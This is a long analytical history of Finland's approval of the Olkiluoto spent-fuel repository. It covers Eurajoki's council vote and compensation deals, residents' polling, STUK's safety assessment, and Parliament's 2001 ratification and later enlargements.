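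Property tax was worth more in the long run. In 1999 Posiva estimated that the repository would yield at most about €1.8 million a year, a level it would reach in 2021. By 2010 the estimate was €3.5 million a year from 2020. The municipality collected €32 million in tax in 2009, including €10 million in property tax and about €5 million in income tax from the workers building TVO's third reactor at Olkiluoto, and ended the year with an exceptional surplus of about €12 million. Most of this prosperity came from the reactor, which TVO decided in 2003 to build there. The repository's expected tax was only about a ninth of the 2009 total. Still, the council had endorsed both projects together in the Olkiluoto Vision, so councillors who wanted the reactor had good reason to support the repository.

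TVO had been the largest employer in Eurajoki for years before the vote. Posiva moved its headquarters to the municipality in 2002, and construction of the third reactor brought in a large temporary workforce. A repository that places a few dozen canisters a year was unlikely to employ as many people as a power plant, though the work should last for about a century.

### The vote of 24 January 2000 and the appeals

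The ministry held its public hearing in Eurajoki on 9 November 1999, and by January STUK had concluded that a favourable decision in principle was justifiable on safety grounds at that stage. On 24 January 2000 the council voted on a favourable statement prepared by the Vuojoki working party, on which the companies had seats. The statement was the municipality's statutory opinion on the companies' own application.

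The council approved the statement by 20 votes to 7, the same margin as for the Vuojoki Agreement eight months earlier. In the statement, the council stipulated that only nuclear waste generated in Finland should go into the repository, which the Act already required.

Jalonen (2014), in a presentation on the Finnish programme, says that councillors voted according to their own opinions, regardless of party. He adds that the Green Party, the most consistent opponent of nuclear power in Finnish politics, has never existed in Eurajoki. The reasons he lists for the majority include jobs, the benefits people had already had from nuclear facilities, and the trust the plant had built up by running well. The studies of the Eurajoki decision report that seven councillors voted against, but not why. The recorded objections to a repository from earlier years are the 1973 condition, the 1993 resolution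 and the safety argument struck from the tax proposals, but attributing any of them to the seven would be a guess.

Two appeals by opponents of the council's decision reached the Administrative Court in February 2000, and in May the dispute moved to the Supreme Administrative Court. That court rejected the challenge, and the council's statement became legally final on 17 November 2000. The Government had waited for the statement to become final, and approved the project 34 days later.

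The litigation delayed the project by less than ten months. It mattered more because it was the only point in the political stage when a resident could ask a court to intervene.

### What residents thought

Judging by the polls, the council seems to have been much more in favour of the repository than the population was. The best continuous evidence is *Energy Attitudes of the Finns*, an annual survey for the Finnish energy industry, which asked whether respondents agreed that "Nuclear waste can be disposed of safely in the Finnish bedrock". Kari and colleagues give the results for Eurajoki from 1984 to 2008. Each year, some respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

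| Year | Eurajoki: agree / disagree (%) | Finland: agree / disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 17 / 60 | 14 / 59 |
| 1993 | 39 / 39 | 21 / 46 |
| 1994 | 45 / 38 | 30 / 48 |
| 1997 | 54 / 34 | 30 / 45 |
| 1999 | 46 / 38 | 30 / 51 |
| 2000 | 45 / 41 | 26 / 54 |
| 2003 | 53 / 23 | 33 / 44 |
| 2004 | 41 / 43 | 29 / 47 |
| 2008 | 41 / 34 | 31 / 44 |

In 1984 Eurajoki's residents were hardly more confident than other Finns that disposal was safe. They were evenly split in 1993, and in 1994, the year the council dropped its ban, those who thought disposal safe outnumbered those who did not for the first time. The council was following residents' opinion, or at least changing along with it. Confidence peaked in 1997 and had slipped by 2000, when 74% of the council voted for the repository. That year, 45% of residents thought disposal in Finnish bedrock was safe and 41% thought it was not.

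The comparison is imperfect because the question was about safety in Finland generally and did not mention Olkiluoto. People could also doubt that disposal was safe and still prefer it to leaving the fuel in pools, or think it safe but want it somewhere else. But the comparison suggests that the council's 20 to 7 vote reflected the balance of opinion among councillors rather than residents.

Three surveys before the vote covered the candidate municipalities directly:

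- In November 1994, weeks before the council removed its ban, researchers sent questionnaires to 300 people in Eurajoki and 600 each in Kuhmo and Äänekoski. About half replied in Eurajoki and Kuhmo, and 58% in Äänekoski.
- In December 1996 the Technical Research Centre of Finland and the University of Jyväskylä sent questionnaires to 600 people in Eurajoki, 1,200 each in Kuhmo and Äänekoski, and 600 elsewhere in Finland. They asked how important people considered various environmental effects of disposal. The overall response rate was 51%, and slightly under half in Eurajoki.
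- In early 1999 Suomen Gallup telephoned a sample equal to 10% of the population in each of the four candidate municipalities, now including Loviisa, to ask how acceptable the project was in general. Posiva paid for the poll and applied for Olkiluoto a few months later.

Eurajoki and Loviisa were the most accepting of the four municipalities, and a later presentation about Eurajoki's experience reports 59% support for final disposal there in 1999. If that figure is right, support for the project was 13 percentage points higher than confidence in its safety, which was 46% that year. That would make sense in a town where many people already lived near the fuel.

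Osmo Kurki, who reported the 1994 survey and later became a communications manager at Posiva, wrote that TVO could keep to its timetable only if more than half of the councillors favoured a repository, which in practice required the support of at least half of residents. In 2000, fewer than half of Eurajoki respondents answered the safety question favourably, but the council approved the project anyway.

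Confidence in Eurajoki kept rising after the Government and Parliament approved the project, and reached 53% against 23% in 2003. A year later the two sides were almost level again. Kari and colleagues suggest that the start of excavation in the summer of 2004 may explain the drop, because until then the repository had existed only in Posiva's plans. If they are right, some residents formed a firm view only after the council had used its one chance to refuse. The drop could also be partly noise, since it was a one-year change in a local sample, but the ratio did not return to its 2003 level in the next four years.

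In June 2008 Kari and colleagues ran a postal survey of people aged 16 to 75 in Eurajoki and six neighbouring municipalities. They sent out 3,000 questionnaires and received 606 usable replies, 245 of them from Eurajoki, a response rate of 20%. Men were more favourable than women on most questions, and people with higher incomes, more education and higher-status jobs were considerably more favourable than others. Supporters of the National Coalition and Centre parties were the most likely to be in favour, and supporters of the Greens and the Christian Democrats the most likely to be against. Kari and colleagues describe a hidden social division with the potential for conflict. The low response rate makes the exact sizes of these gaps uncertain.

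### Whether this was consent

The bluntest criticism, that the companies bought the vote, has some merit. According to Kojo, the municipality asked for compensation in return for a favourable statement and made the date of the council's vote the deadline for the last payment. He argues that these negotiations were very important in securing local acceptance, and that earlier accounts of Finland's smooth site selection left them out, perhaps deliberately in some cases.

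The usual reply is that a community that takes a whole country's waste deserves something in return. This seems right to me, but incomplete.

The municipality's own politicians raised the demand, and the sums were modest beside its tax income. The 2008 survey also somewhat supports the view that money was not decisive. Eurajoki residents who expected the repository to be good for the municipality's social and cultural development were the most willing to accept it, and this mattered more than expectations about jobs and the economy. But residents' answers eight years later are weak evidence of why 20 councillors voted as they did when the municipality faced a refund it could not easily pay.

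Eurajoki's dependence on TVO is a more serious problem than the size of the payments. TVO was the largest employer and taxpayer, it was recovering tax through the courts, and it part-owned the company that wanted the site. Eurajoki could still refuse, but it had far more to lose by refusing than Kuhmo did.

Eurajoki accepted the repository mainly because its residents had long been familiar with nuclear work. They had lived beside two reactors for about twenty years and had seen for themselves how TVO behaved as an operator. In *First of its Kind*, Kari (2020) tests two explanations for acceptance against the 2008 survey. The "nuclear oasis" explanation attributes it to economic dependence, while "industry awareness" attributes it to a culture that has grown used to the industry. He finds neither sufficient. Acceptance depended on a broader judgement about whether the project was good for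 the community, and on the community's relationship with the company.

Eurajoki's familiarity with TVO was a sound basis for judging whether the company ran a plant well, but a much weaker one for judging whether copper and clay would hold for ten thousand years. The municipality had almost no evidence of its own on that question. Candidate municipalities could nominate members to the steering group for the State's social science research, but not for the technical research on safety. They could not commission State-funded studies and were unwilling to pay for their own. Kojo notes that the Finnish municipalities consulted no independent experts. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) calls the result a "bystander partnership", in which the municipality trusted the safety authorities and concerned itself mainly with the local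 economy. Leaving safety to STUK is defensible, provided that STUK can still stop the project later, but it means that the council's vote added little independent scrutiny of safety.

The secrecy is harder to defend. The council voted openly on the Vuojoki Agreement, and Kojo cites coverage of the deal in the regional newspaper *Satakunnan Kansa* two days later, so residents could learn what the municipality would receive, but not how the two sides had arrived at the deal. The record of the deleted safety argument became available to researchers only in 2006, five years after Parliament had ratified the project. Negotiators often need privacy to make offers, but that need ended when the parties signed the agreements, and it hardly justifies hiding a change to a public authority's statement about risk.

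Eurajoki held no referendum on the repository. The law did not require one, and elected representatives had the authority to decide. In a survey of policymakers in the candidate municipalities, 79% of those in Eurajoki agreed that the council should have the final word, although they were endorsing their own role. Kari and colleagues add that local decision-makers did not favour new forms of participation alongside representative government, and that the municipalities lacked the money and skills to organise them. Given the polls, a referendum in 2000 might have gone either way. A vote in favour would have made the council's consent much harder to dispute.

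The neighbouring municipalities had the weakest position. Eura, Kiukainen, Lappi, Luvia, Nakkila and the town of Rauma had no veto and would receive no property tax from the repository. Giving every neighbour a veto would probably have made any site impossible, and some people will live just outside the boundary wherever the law draws it. Yet a rumour that the repository might be built a few hundred metres over the municipal border helped to change minds in Eurajoki. Eurajoki would then have been a neighbour without a veto, although the rock and the fuel would have been the same.

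## The Government's decision of December 2000 and the safety question it asked

Eurajoki's favourable statement became legally final on 17 November 2000. Posiva's application of May 1999 had covered fuel containing between 2,600 and 9,000 tonnes of uranium. The upper figure allowed for two new reactors and for running the four existing ones for up to 60 years. In a letter of 23 November, Posiva reduced its request to fuel from the existing reactors, about 4,000 tonnes at most, and asked the Government to consider another 2,500 tonnes later, with TVO's pending application for a new reactor. The Government agreed, and on 21 December it found that a repository for the smaller amount was in the overall interest of society.

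Eurajoki's council had voted in January, when the application still covered 9,000 tonnes, so the municipality appears to have supported a larger repository than the one the Government approved.

### The two preconditions

Before weighing benefits against drawbacks, the Government had to establish that the municipality was in favour and that no obstacle to safety had come to light. It covered the municipality's position in two sentences, noting that the council's statement was favourable and legally valid. It did not mention the 20 to 7 vote or the loans, and did not need to, because the Act requires only that the municipality be in favour.

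On safety, the Government relied on STUK's preliminary assessment, the environmental impact assessment, the studies attached to the application and the statements the ministry had collected. The ministry had consulted bodies as different as the Ministry of Defence and the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation, and the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate commented under a 1976 Nordic agreement. The Government found nothing in this material to indicate that Posiva could not build a safe facility.

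The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle ydinenergialaiksi ja eräiksi siihen liittyviksi laeiksi* (1985), the bill for the Nuclear Energy Act, acknowledges that the overall interest of society could itself be said to require safety. It still makes safety a separate principle, so that the authorities would settle it as a question of law and not weigh it against other factors. The overall interest was left to policy discretion. A known obstacle to safety would therefore have stopped the repository, however many jobs it brought and however much Finland needed a place for its spent fuel.

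### Finding no obstacle and demonstrating safety

Under the safety precondition, the Government had to consider only whether anything in the evidence indicated that Posiva could not build a safe repository. A construction licence would require evidence that the planned repository would be safe.

If nobody had ever studied Olkiluoto, nobody would have found anything wrong with it, so the site would have met the safety requirement for a decision in principle but not the one for a construction licence. The Act guards against this by requiring an application with studies attached and an assessment by STUK. But the value of finding no obstacle still depends on how likely the investigators were to notice a fatal flaw if there was one.

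Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that a safe repository is possible at a site is 80% before any investigation, and that the investigators never raise a false alarm. Suppose they then find no fatal flaws. If they would have caught half of all such flaws, the chance rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 89%. If they would have caught nine in ten, it rises to about 98%. If they had no means of catching any, it stays at 80%. The official finding would be the same in all three cases.

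By 2000, a flaw in the basic idea would probably have shown up. Swedish and Finnish researchers had studied the combination of copper, clay and crystalline rock for almost two decades, and STUK's ten foreign experts noted that no major problem had emerged. But problems with the rock at repository depth or with canister manufacturing could easily have gone unnoticed, because nobody had excavated to that depth at Olkiluoto or made a full-size canister that met the specification.

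Because of the form of the precondition, once STUK and the ministries had found no obstacle, anyone who disagreed had to produce a fact that counted against the project. Participants in a workshop at Turku in November 2001 said that opponents could not afford independent experts, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Stakeholder Involvement and Confidence in the Process of Decision-making* (2002). The argument that Posiva had not yet proved its canisters would last was a good objection to a construction licence. It did not show that the legal precondition for the decision in principle was unmet, although the Government could have counted it as a drawback and the council could have refused because of it.

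The Technical Research Centre of Finland reviewed for STUK the ways in which copper might fail early, including local corrosion, cracking under stress and slow deformation, and concluded that these needed more research. In 2000 this research could be left to the following decade, but if the question had still been open when Posiva applied for a construction licence, it could have been a reason to refuse.

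The Act is less clear about how strong adverse evidence must be to block a project. The Finnish text, which the Government quoted in a document sent to Parliament about the 1993 reactor application, uses the verb *osoittaa*, which can mean "show" or "indicate". The unofficial English translation of the 2000 decision uses "indicate". Little short of proof would block a project if the facts must *show* that a safe facility is impossible, but a serious unexplained finding might be enough to *indicate* it. The question did not arise in 2000, because STUK reported no facts that would meet either standard.

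Jukka Laaksonen, then STUK's director general, said at Turku that the decision in principle had not required a definite conclusion on safety. He said STUK would need at least ten more years before it had enough assurance for a construction permit.

### What STUK examined

The ministry asked STUK for its assessment on 24 June 1999. STUK collected statements from four Finnish research institutions and commissioned a panel of ten foreign specialists, five working in Britain, three in Sweden, one in the United States and one in Canada, who met on 9 and 10 September. STUK's later slides on the licensing place its appraisal before the municipality's acceptance, so Eurajoki's council had the appraisal when it voted on 24 January 2000. Residents who spoke at the public hearing on 9 November probably had not yet seen it, because one of the statements STUK used is dated 1 November.

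The foreign panel was a stronger outside check than the four Finnish institutions. One of the four, the Technical Research Centre, had prepared Posiva's long-term safety assessment, TILA-99, and all four took part in the publicly funded waste research programme. They reported that nothing in their own fields indicated that the concept would fail the safety requirements.

The safety requirements dated from March 1999. For at least the first several thousand years, the most exposed people near the site must receive less than 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year from the repository. For later periods, when nobody can predict how people will live, STUK limits the amount of each radioactive substance that may escape into the environment.

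TILA-99 assumed that something had gone wrong, then calculated how radioactive substances would move through the clay and rock and reach people through a well. STUK compared the results with the limits, in some cases after making its own assumptions about timing. Ruokola gives the following results.

| Assumed failure | Calculated result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One canister has a pinhole from the start, and the other barriers work | Under 0.000001 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year |
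| The pinhole grows and the clay deteriorates within the first thousands of years | 0.0001 to 0.001 mSv a year per canister | 0.1 mSv a year |
| Every canister fails between 10,000 and 50,000 years from now | Tin-126 at 30% of its release limit, other critical substances at 10% or less | Release limit for each substance |
| Rock movement after an ice age breaks some tens of canisters | About 2 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year, after multiplying the dose by its probability |

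Releases from a leaking canister would be far below the limits, which is why STUK was calm about the possibility of a few bad welds. Releases would stay within the limits even if every canister failed, as long as the clay and the rock performed as assumed.

In the rock movement case, the worst in the assessment, the calculated dose is about twenty times the limit, so the repository complies only if the chance of such an event is below about one in twenty. STUK judged that the chance would be small if Posiva placed the repository well, but that any estimate was highly uncertain given what was then known. Compliance in this case therefore depended on expert judgement about an event tens of thousands of years away.

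### The uncertainties STUK listed

STUK said in the same document that safety had not yet been demonstrated with the certainty required for a construction licence. It named four areas that needed work: making the canisters, the long-term performance of the canister and clay, the properties of the site, and the method of safety assessment.

The most concrete problem was the canister. Posiva had recently made its first full-size copper and iron canister, but the metal's structure did not meet the required quality. SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's spent fuel, had the same difficulty with its prototypes. STUK said it would have to reach a definite judgement on quality by the construction licence at the latest.

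The clay also had to keep its properties. The panel wanted Posiva to examine whether corroding iron inside a damaged canister might swell and push the clay aside, and whether a heavy canister might slowly sink through it. STUK added that the repository must limit heat and the amount of potassium and carbonate near the clay.

Some of the weaknesses were in TILA-99 itself. It kept its geological values constant over time, although uncertainty about them grows. The case it calculated for badly performing clay did not represent situations in which the clay might really fail. It assumed substantially more dilution of any escaped material in water than some Swedish assessments did, which made the calculated doses lower. It also counted keeping canisters away from fractures that carried a lot of water as a safety benefit. The panel rejected this argument outright, because a fracture that is tight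 today may not stay tight through an ice age. The panel judged the treatment of possible future events to be behind the state of the art and unsuitable for a construction licence.

Nevertheless, the panel found the concept fundamentally sound. It agreed that the canister and clay together could contain the waste for at least hundreds of thousands of years, provided that the canisters had no initial defects, the surrounding chemistry stayed stable, corrosive substances reached the copper only by slow diffusion through the clay, and the nearby rock did not shift. These were largely the matters Posiva still had to investigate.

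The panel found no grounds for refusing the decision in principle, but it wanted the approval to include specific research requirements. It sorted the open questions into those Posiva should settle before locating its shaft or tunnel, those to be resolved by 2010, and those Posiva could answer only by studying the site further. STUK similarly concluded that a favourable decision was "currently justified" on safety grounds, provided the Government required enough research before the construction licence.

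STUK went further in parts of its statement, arguing that a long delay would make it hard to keep the necessary experts, especially if Finland built no more reactors, and would add significant costs. A shortage of experts is a safety concern, but cost is a weaker reason for a safety regulator to give. With these arguments, STUK was supporting the pace of a project that it might later have to stop.

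### Why the Government found the repository in the overall interest

Once both preconditions were met, the Government had to weigh policy matters, including the country's energy supply. A repository produces no electricity, so the Government linked it to energy supply indirectly, as part of the safe use of nuclear power.

The Government's main reason was that the waste already existed and Finland had to deal with it. The 1994 amendment required disposal within the country. Posiva argued in its application that storage in pools could not count as permanent disposal, and that burial near the surface could hardly be safe for long in Finnish conditions. Reprocessing would still leave highly radioactive waste. The Government added that it saw no other feasible method that complied with the Act, and that the present generation should not leave its waste for later ones to manage.

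Much of the Government's reasoning concerned continuity. It cited the 1983 timetable and the ministry's confirmations of it in 1991 and 1995, and stated that no change in energy policy, society or the economics of waste management called for altering these plans. It also thought that uninterrupted work would help keep Finnish expertise at its existing level.

The Government had fewer options to weigh than the phrase "overall interest of society" suggests. By 2000 the law had ruled out export, and the Government's policy since 1983 had ruled out storage as a long-term method. The realistic alternative was to wait for better methods or more evidence. At Turku, a speaker reported that the Finnish Environment Institute had wanted more information on alternatives during the environmental assessment. The protest movement in Loviisa preferred long-term surface storage there to a repository in Eurajoki.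 The Government did consider reprocessing and ways to make the waste less hazardous, but mainly to explain that some waste would still need disposal.

The Government found no negative social or economic effects that would be more significant in Eurajoki than in the other candidate municipalities, and it said much the same about damage to the municipality's image. Any harm that a repository would do equally in all four places therefore did not count against Olkiluoto. This is a reasonable way to choose between sites, but it does not measure the total harm to the chosen municipality.

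The Government's language on safety was also stronger than the legal precondition required. In its reasons it wrote that "according to the current knowledge, the proposed final disposal concept is safe", and that studies showed the rock at Olkiluoto was good enough for a repository that would meet the requirements. STUK had written that the concept had good potential to comply, but that confirming this would take substantial further work. A reader of the Government's reasons could therefore think that the authorities had already settled the question of safety. The difference is too small to undermine the decision, since the Government also required the missing evidence.

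Others made similar simplifications. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of the Turku workshop lists the safety authority's approval of the technical project among the steps before the vote in Parliament. At the time, Nuclear Engineering International quoted the secretary general of Foratom, the European nuclear industry association, as saying that the decision "demolishes" the claim that nobody knows what to do with nuclear waste.

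### Limits on what the Government approved

According to Heinonen, Paltemaa and Hämäläinen (2014), in *Regulatory Review and Assessment of the 2012 Construction License Application*, the decision settled the site and let Posiva build an underground rock characterisation facility, Onkalo, there. It did not allow Posiva to build the disposal tunnels or bring in any fuel. The Government set several further limits:

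- **Amount.** The repository could hold about 4,000 tU at most, which the Government based on the existing reactors' current operating licences.
- **Time.** The decision would expire unless Posiva applied for a construction licence within 15 years of Parliament's vote. Posiva did so in December 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator approves Posiva's waste repository plan*, more than three years before the deadline.
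- **Money.** Posiva would have no right to compensation if the Government refused the construction licence.
- **Evidence.** Posiva had to report on the effects of salty water, on the barriers and on reopening the repository. It also had to study transport methods and the effects on plants and animals.
- **Later review.** The overall interest of society would come up again at the later licences, and the ministry could meanwhile require the power companies to follow other methods of managing spent fuel.

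The Government gave two main reasons for the 4,000-tonne cap. First, nobody had yet approved new reactors or longer operation of the old ones, and building more space than the existing Finnish plants needed would not serve the purpose of the ban on foreign waste. Second, fuel cools for decades before disposal, which would leave time to enlarge the repository. According to STUK's report, a 4,000-tonne repository would cover about one square kilometre on a single level, and a substantially larger one would extend beyond the area where Posiva had concentrated its investigations, which was another reason for caution. Later decisions raised the cap.

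The requirement on reopening came partly from public discussion. STUK noted that Posiva's original design did not provide for retrieving the canisters. Juhani Vira of Posiva said at Turku that retrieval came up during the environmental assessment, and he described the Government's requirement as an important result of that process. STUK did not expect that anyone would ever dig up the fuel for safety reasons, and thought its value as a raw material was a more likely reason.

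### Whether the consent was informed

The case against the early decision is that people cannot know what they are consenting to before the evidence exists. When Eurajoki's council declined to use its only veto and the Government gave its approval, the regulator, STUK, said that safety had not been demonstrated to the standard required for building. Posiva had not fixed some basic features of the design either. The repository might lie anywhere between 400 and 700 metres down, and the canisters might stand in vertical holes or lie in horizontal tunnels.

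The force of this point depends on what the council agreed to. If it agreed that the repository was safe, it did so without adequate grounds. But the council can also be understood as having agreed to host a repository if STUK later found it safe. For that, it needed information about traffic, jobs, taxes, the source of the waste and the body that would judge safety, all of which it had. Altti Lucander, a council member, took much the same view at Turku, saying that the community had the main responsibility for accepting a facility and had to rely on the regulator as its specialist adviser. A complete safety case would have given the council more to rely on, but probably not much more that it could check for itself.

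Conditional consent is a respectable idea, and STUK did later examine the fuller evidence in its review of the long-term safety case (STUK 2015). But STUK decides whether the repository meets the legal limits, and residents might reasonably care about something else. They might, for example, be unwilling to accept a small and poorly known chance of a dose above the limit after the next ice age, even if the regulator is satisfied. If such a concern became clearer after 2000, the council had no further vote, whereas the Government could still reconsider the whole project at each licence. The charge of uninformed consent is therefore considerably stronger against the municipality's decision than against the Government's.

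The argument for early consent starts from the cost of refusing later. In the 1985 bill, the Finnish Government said that the decision should come as early as possible, for the benefit of both society and the applicant. It said that a decision Parliament leaves in force in substance only permits the applicant to continue preparing and meets one condition for a construction licence. A municipality that refuses at this stage wastes some drilling and planning. If it refuses after the company has built a repository, it wastes a large part of the project's cost, and everyone involved will press it to agree.

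The argument is stronger at Olkiluoto than in this general version, because the missing evidence lay underground. STUK and its panel agreed that Posiva needed to study the rock at repository depth. STUK also pointed out that an underground facility was a large investment, and it declined to say whether Posiva could lawfully make it before the decision in principle, given the Act's limits on spending in advance. The facility, Onkalo, was also planned to become part of the repository, so waiting for full information would have meant letting Posiva excavate the first part of the repository before anyone had agreed to host it.

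Refusal was difficult in 2000 too. Posiva had narrowed the search to one site after nearly two decades of work, and both the Government and STUK cited the need to continue that work as a reason for approval. The municipality had signed an agreement with Posiva and was struggling to repay tax to TVO. Opposition was probably easier when several sites were still being considered. Kimmo Tuikka of the protest movement in Äänekoski said at Turku that the movement had helped to elect a more sceptical council, and Posiva then applied for Olkiluoto alone. The 2000 decision came before the most expensive commitments, but well after the national policy had gathered momentum.

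Even with that qualification, the defenders are right that a vote before excavation protects a municipality in a way that a later vote cannot. But this does not show that one vote is enough. Parliament could have required the council's support at the decision in principle and again at the construction licence, when the safety case was ready.

The main objection to a second vote is that a municipality could wait until the company had spent heavily and then demand more money. This is realistic, since Eurajoki had already made the date of its vote a deadline for a deal with TVO. The companies might also refuse to pay for underground research if the host could still withdraw. But they went ahead even though the Government could refuse the construction licence without compensation, which was a similar risk. A second vote limited to new information about safety would have left less room for bargaining,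 though a council that wanted more money could probably have found a safety reason.

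## Parliament's vote of 2001 and the enlargements that followed

The Government's approval of December 2000 could not take effect until Parliament had voted on it. Parliament could not amend the decision, so a member who wanted a smaller repository or a stricter research programme had to accept or reject it as a whole.

### Two committees and a resolution

On 7 February 2001 Parliament referred the decision to its commerce committee and asked the environment committee for an opinion. Both committees visited Olkiluoto. The environment committee heard Posiva, STUK and Eurajoki's leaders, and also Greenpeace and the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation. Its opinion of 16 March, Eduskunta's *Ympäristövaliokunnan lausunto 2/2001 vp* (2001), supported ratification. (Eduskunta is Parliament's Finnish name, and Riksdagen its Swedish one.)

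The committee also found a partial way round the ban on amendments. It reasoned that by leaving the decision in force, Parliament would also approve the Government's reasons and the research requirements in them. It therefore wanted the Government to report the research results to Parliament before granting any construction licence. The commerce committee included this in a draft resolution in its report of 3 May, Eduskunta's *Talousvaliokunnan mietintö 6/2001 vp* (2001), and Parliament adopted the resolution together with its vote.

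The resolution gave Parliament a right to information but no second vote. The Government took more than 14 years to deliver the promised report. The minister Olli Rehn opened a debate on it on 11 November 2015 (Eduskunta 2015). By then members could discuss the repository but could no longer overturn the decision in principle.

### The arguments for and against

Some of the environment committee's witnesses wanted Parliament to wait because they thought nobody had yet shown a safe and risk-free method of disposal. They wanted the fuel to stay in monitored storage while research continued.

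They thought it too early to dig, and feared that an underground laboratory would damage the rock meant to hold the waste. They cited Britain, where in 1997 the authorities refused the waste company Nirex permission for underground research at Sellafield because the rock was too complex and too little was known about how water and gas moved through its fractures. The committee answered that the Finnish companies had compared sites for years, and that building the repository would disturb the rock in much the same way as a laboratory, so it was better to measure the disturbance beforehand. It accepted part of the objection and wanted a thorough public evaluation of Posiva's survey of the undisturbed rock before excavation began.

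The critics also pointed out that the original nationwide screening had not identified Olkiluoto. The committee explained that TVO had identified intact blocks of rock from the shape of the land, a method that does not work on the coast as it does inland. The screening therefore left out the coast, and TVO studied Olkiluoto separately because it was then looking for a site for its own reactors' fuel. This explanation makes the exception look less arbitrary, but it also means that TVO gave no other stretch of coast the same attention in the 1980s.

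The hardest objection to answer concerned the next ice age. Witnesses said that permafrost, the weight of the ice and earthquakes as it melted might shift the rock and break canisters. The committee conceded that, according to the experts, nobody could be certain the repository would withstand such changes. It relied on radioactive decay. Spent fuel is about 10,000 times as radioactive as natural uranium when it goes underground, about 100 times after 1,000 years, 10 times after 10,000 years, and roughly level with it after 200,000. Most witnesses therefore regarded the first 10,000 years as the critical period, and some recent research suggested that the ice would come much later than people had thought. The committee still wanted Posiva to settle the ice age question before it applied for a construction licence.

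The supporters' best argument was that the fuel already existed and that storing it had risks too. The environment committee thought that fuel kept at the surface for a long time was exposed to sabotage, social instability and natural disasters. It also wanted the companies to dispose of the fuel while they were still in business, since the existing reactors had only 20 to 40 years left. The commerce committee added that continued storage needs constant maintenance, and hoped that Finland might export its expertise. By the end of 2000 the State fund for nuclear waste held about 6.6 billion marks, or €1.1 billion.

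The two committees dealt less thoroughly with costs after closure. The environment committee noted that the State would have to pay for any monitoring or reopening, said it had received too little information on costs, and asked the commerce committee to find out more. The commerce committee replied that there should be no such costs if everything went to plan, and that anyone who wanted to recover the fuel for its value should pay for the recovery. The reply did not address the costs if something went wrong.

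The environment committee described the decision as an "interim decision" that merely took the project to its next research stage. This was fair to the extent that Posiva still needed two licences, but it described Parliament's position less well, because the Government grants both. Members who voted yes because many questions were still open would not get to vote once those questions were answered.

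### The vote of 18 May 2001

Leena Luhtanen, the Social Democrat who chaired the commerce committee, opened the plenary debate on 16 May. The unrevised minutes, Eduskunta's *PTK 60/2001 vp* (2001), record her saying that one significant reason for approval was that Eurajoki had supported the project unanimously. The council had voted 20 to 7 in favour. Her mistake may have come from the municipality's representatives, who had told her committee of very broad agreement in Eurajoki.

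Parliament left the decision in force on 18 May. Its formal reply to the Government, which Riksdagen (2001) published in Swedish, records the outcome and the resolution but not the vote count. In the trade press, Nuclear Engineering International reported 159 votes to 3, with 37 members absent and one abstaining, while NS Energy reported 149 to 3. The figure of 159 is more credible because, with the 3 opposing votes, the absences and the abstention, it adds up to Parliament's 200 seats.

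Only three members voted against, although the Greens alone held 11 seats and opposed nuclear power as a group. At least eight Greens must therefore have voted in favour, abstained or stayed away. The Green member of the commerce committee, Janina Andersson, had signed its report, and nobody on either committee recorded a dissent. Opponents of nuclear power could consistently support the repository because it was for waste that the country already had or would certainly produce. The 37 absences weaken the result a little, but the decision would have passed easily even if every absent member had voted against it.

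### Whether the repository cleared the way for a fifth reactor

TVO applied for a decision in principle on a fifth Finnish reactor on 15 November 2000. Eight days later, Posiva asked the Government to postpone the decision on that reactor's fuel. Otherwise, Parliament would have voted in 2001 on disposing of fuel from a reactor it had not approved.

The Government maintained that the repository and a new reactor were unconnected, and the environment committee stressed that the decision was neither for nor against more nuclear power. But Nuclear Engineering International predicted that ratification was certain to help pave the way for a fifth reactor. The Government was legally correct, since the decision covered only the four existing reactors and obliged nobody to approve another. The magazine had the stronger political argument. Parliament had rejected a new reactor by 107 votes to 90 in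 1993, partly because the companies had no solution for their spent fuel, and after May 2001 they could point to an approved site.

On 17 January 2002 the Government approved the new reactor by ten votes to six and made a separate decision in principle to enlarge the repository for its fuel. WISE (2002), an anti-nuclear information service, reported that Foreign Minister Erkki Tuomioja voted in favour only so that Parliament could decide. It also cited a newspaper survey of members of Parliament in which 69 were for the reactor, 60 against and 71 uncertain.

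The two committees now disagreed. In Eduskunta's *Ympäristövaliokunnan lausunto 8/2002 vp* (2002), the environment committee opposed the enlargement because it opposed the reactor, with four of its 14 members dissenting. It observed that even Finland had not yet finally solved disposal. STUK had warned in September 2001 that Posiva would need more than the planned ten years to acquire the knowledge for a construction licence, although STUK still thought a start in the early 2020s realistic.

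The committee also proposed that, if Parliament did accept the reactor, the power company should remain financially liable for the new waste for 50 years after the repository closed. Officials had considered changing the State's liability in connection with the first decision, but dropped the idea because the owners of the existing reactors had invested under the old rules. That reason did not apply to the new reactor, because construction had not started.

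The commerce committee recommended both decisions. In Riksdagen's *Ekonomiutskottets betänkande 10/2002 rd* (2002), it explained that it supported the enlargement for consistency, because it had supported the reactor. It did not adopt the proposal on liability, and noted that Parliament could comment on such questions when it discussed the Government's annual report. Five of its 17 members, all of whom had signed the report of 2001, dissented because they opposed the reactor.

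Parliament ratified both decisions in 2002. The repository probably made the reactor easier to approve, but it is hard to say by how much, because other things had changed since 1993. NS Energy (2002) described the political climate and public opinion as slightly more favourable to nuclear power than in 1993. The trade and industry minister, Sinikka Mönkäre, argued for the reactor mainly on the grounds of electricity supply, stable prices and the need to replace coal to meet Finland's emissions commitments.

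### How the permitted amount changed

The size of the repository changed several times between Posiva's application and the operating licence, and Eurajoki's council had a say in only some of the changes.

| Step | Amount of spent fuel | Reactors covered | Eurajoki's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, May 1999 | 2,600 to 9,000 tU | Four existing, two possible new ones | Council in favour, January 2000 |
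| Posiva's letter, November 2000 | About 6,500 tU | Four existing, one proposed by TVO | No new statement |
| Decision ratified in 2001 | About 4,000 tU | Four existing | Statement of January 2000 |
| Enlargement ratified in 2002 | About 2,500 tU more | Olkiluoto 3 | Statement of January 2000 again |
| Enlargement ratified in 2010 | A further amount | Olkiluoto 4, which TVO never built | New application, so new support required |
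| Operating licence, October 2026 | 6,500 tU | Five reactors | Consent not required |

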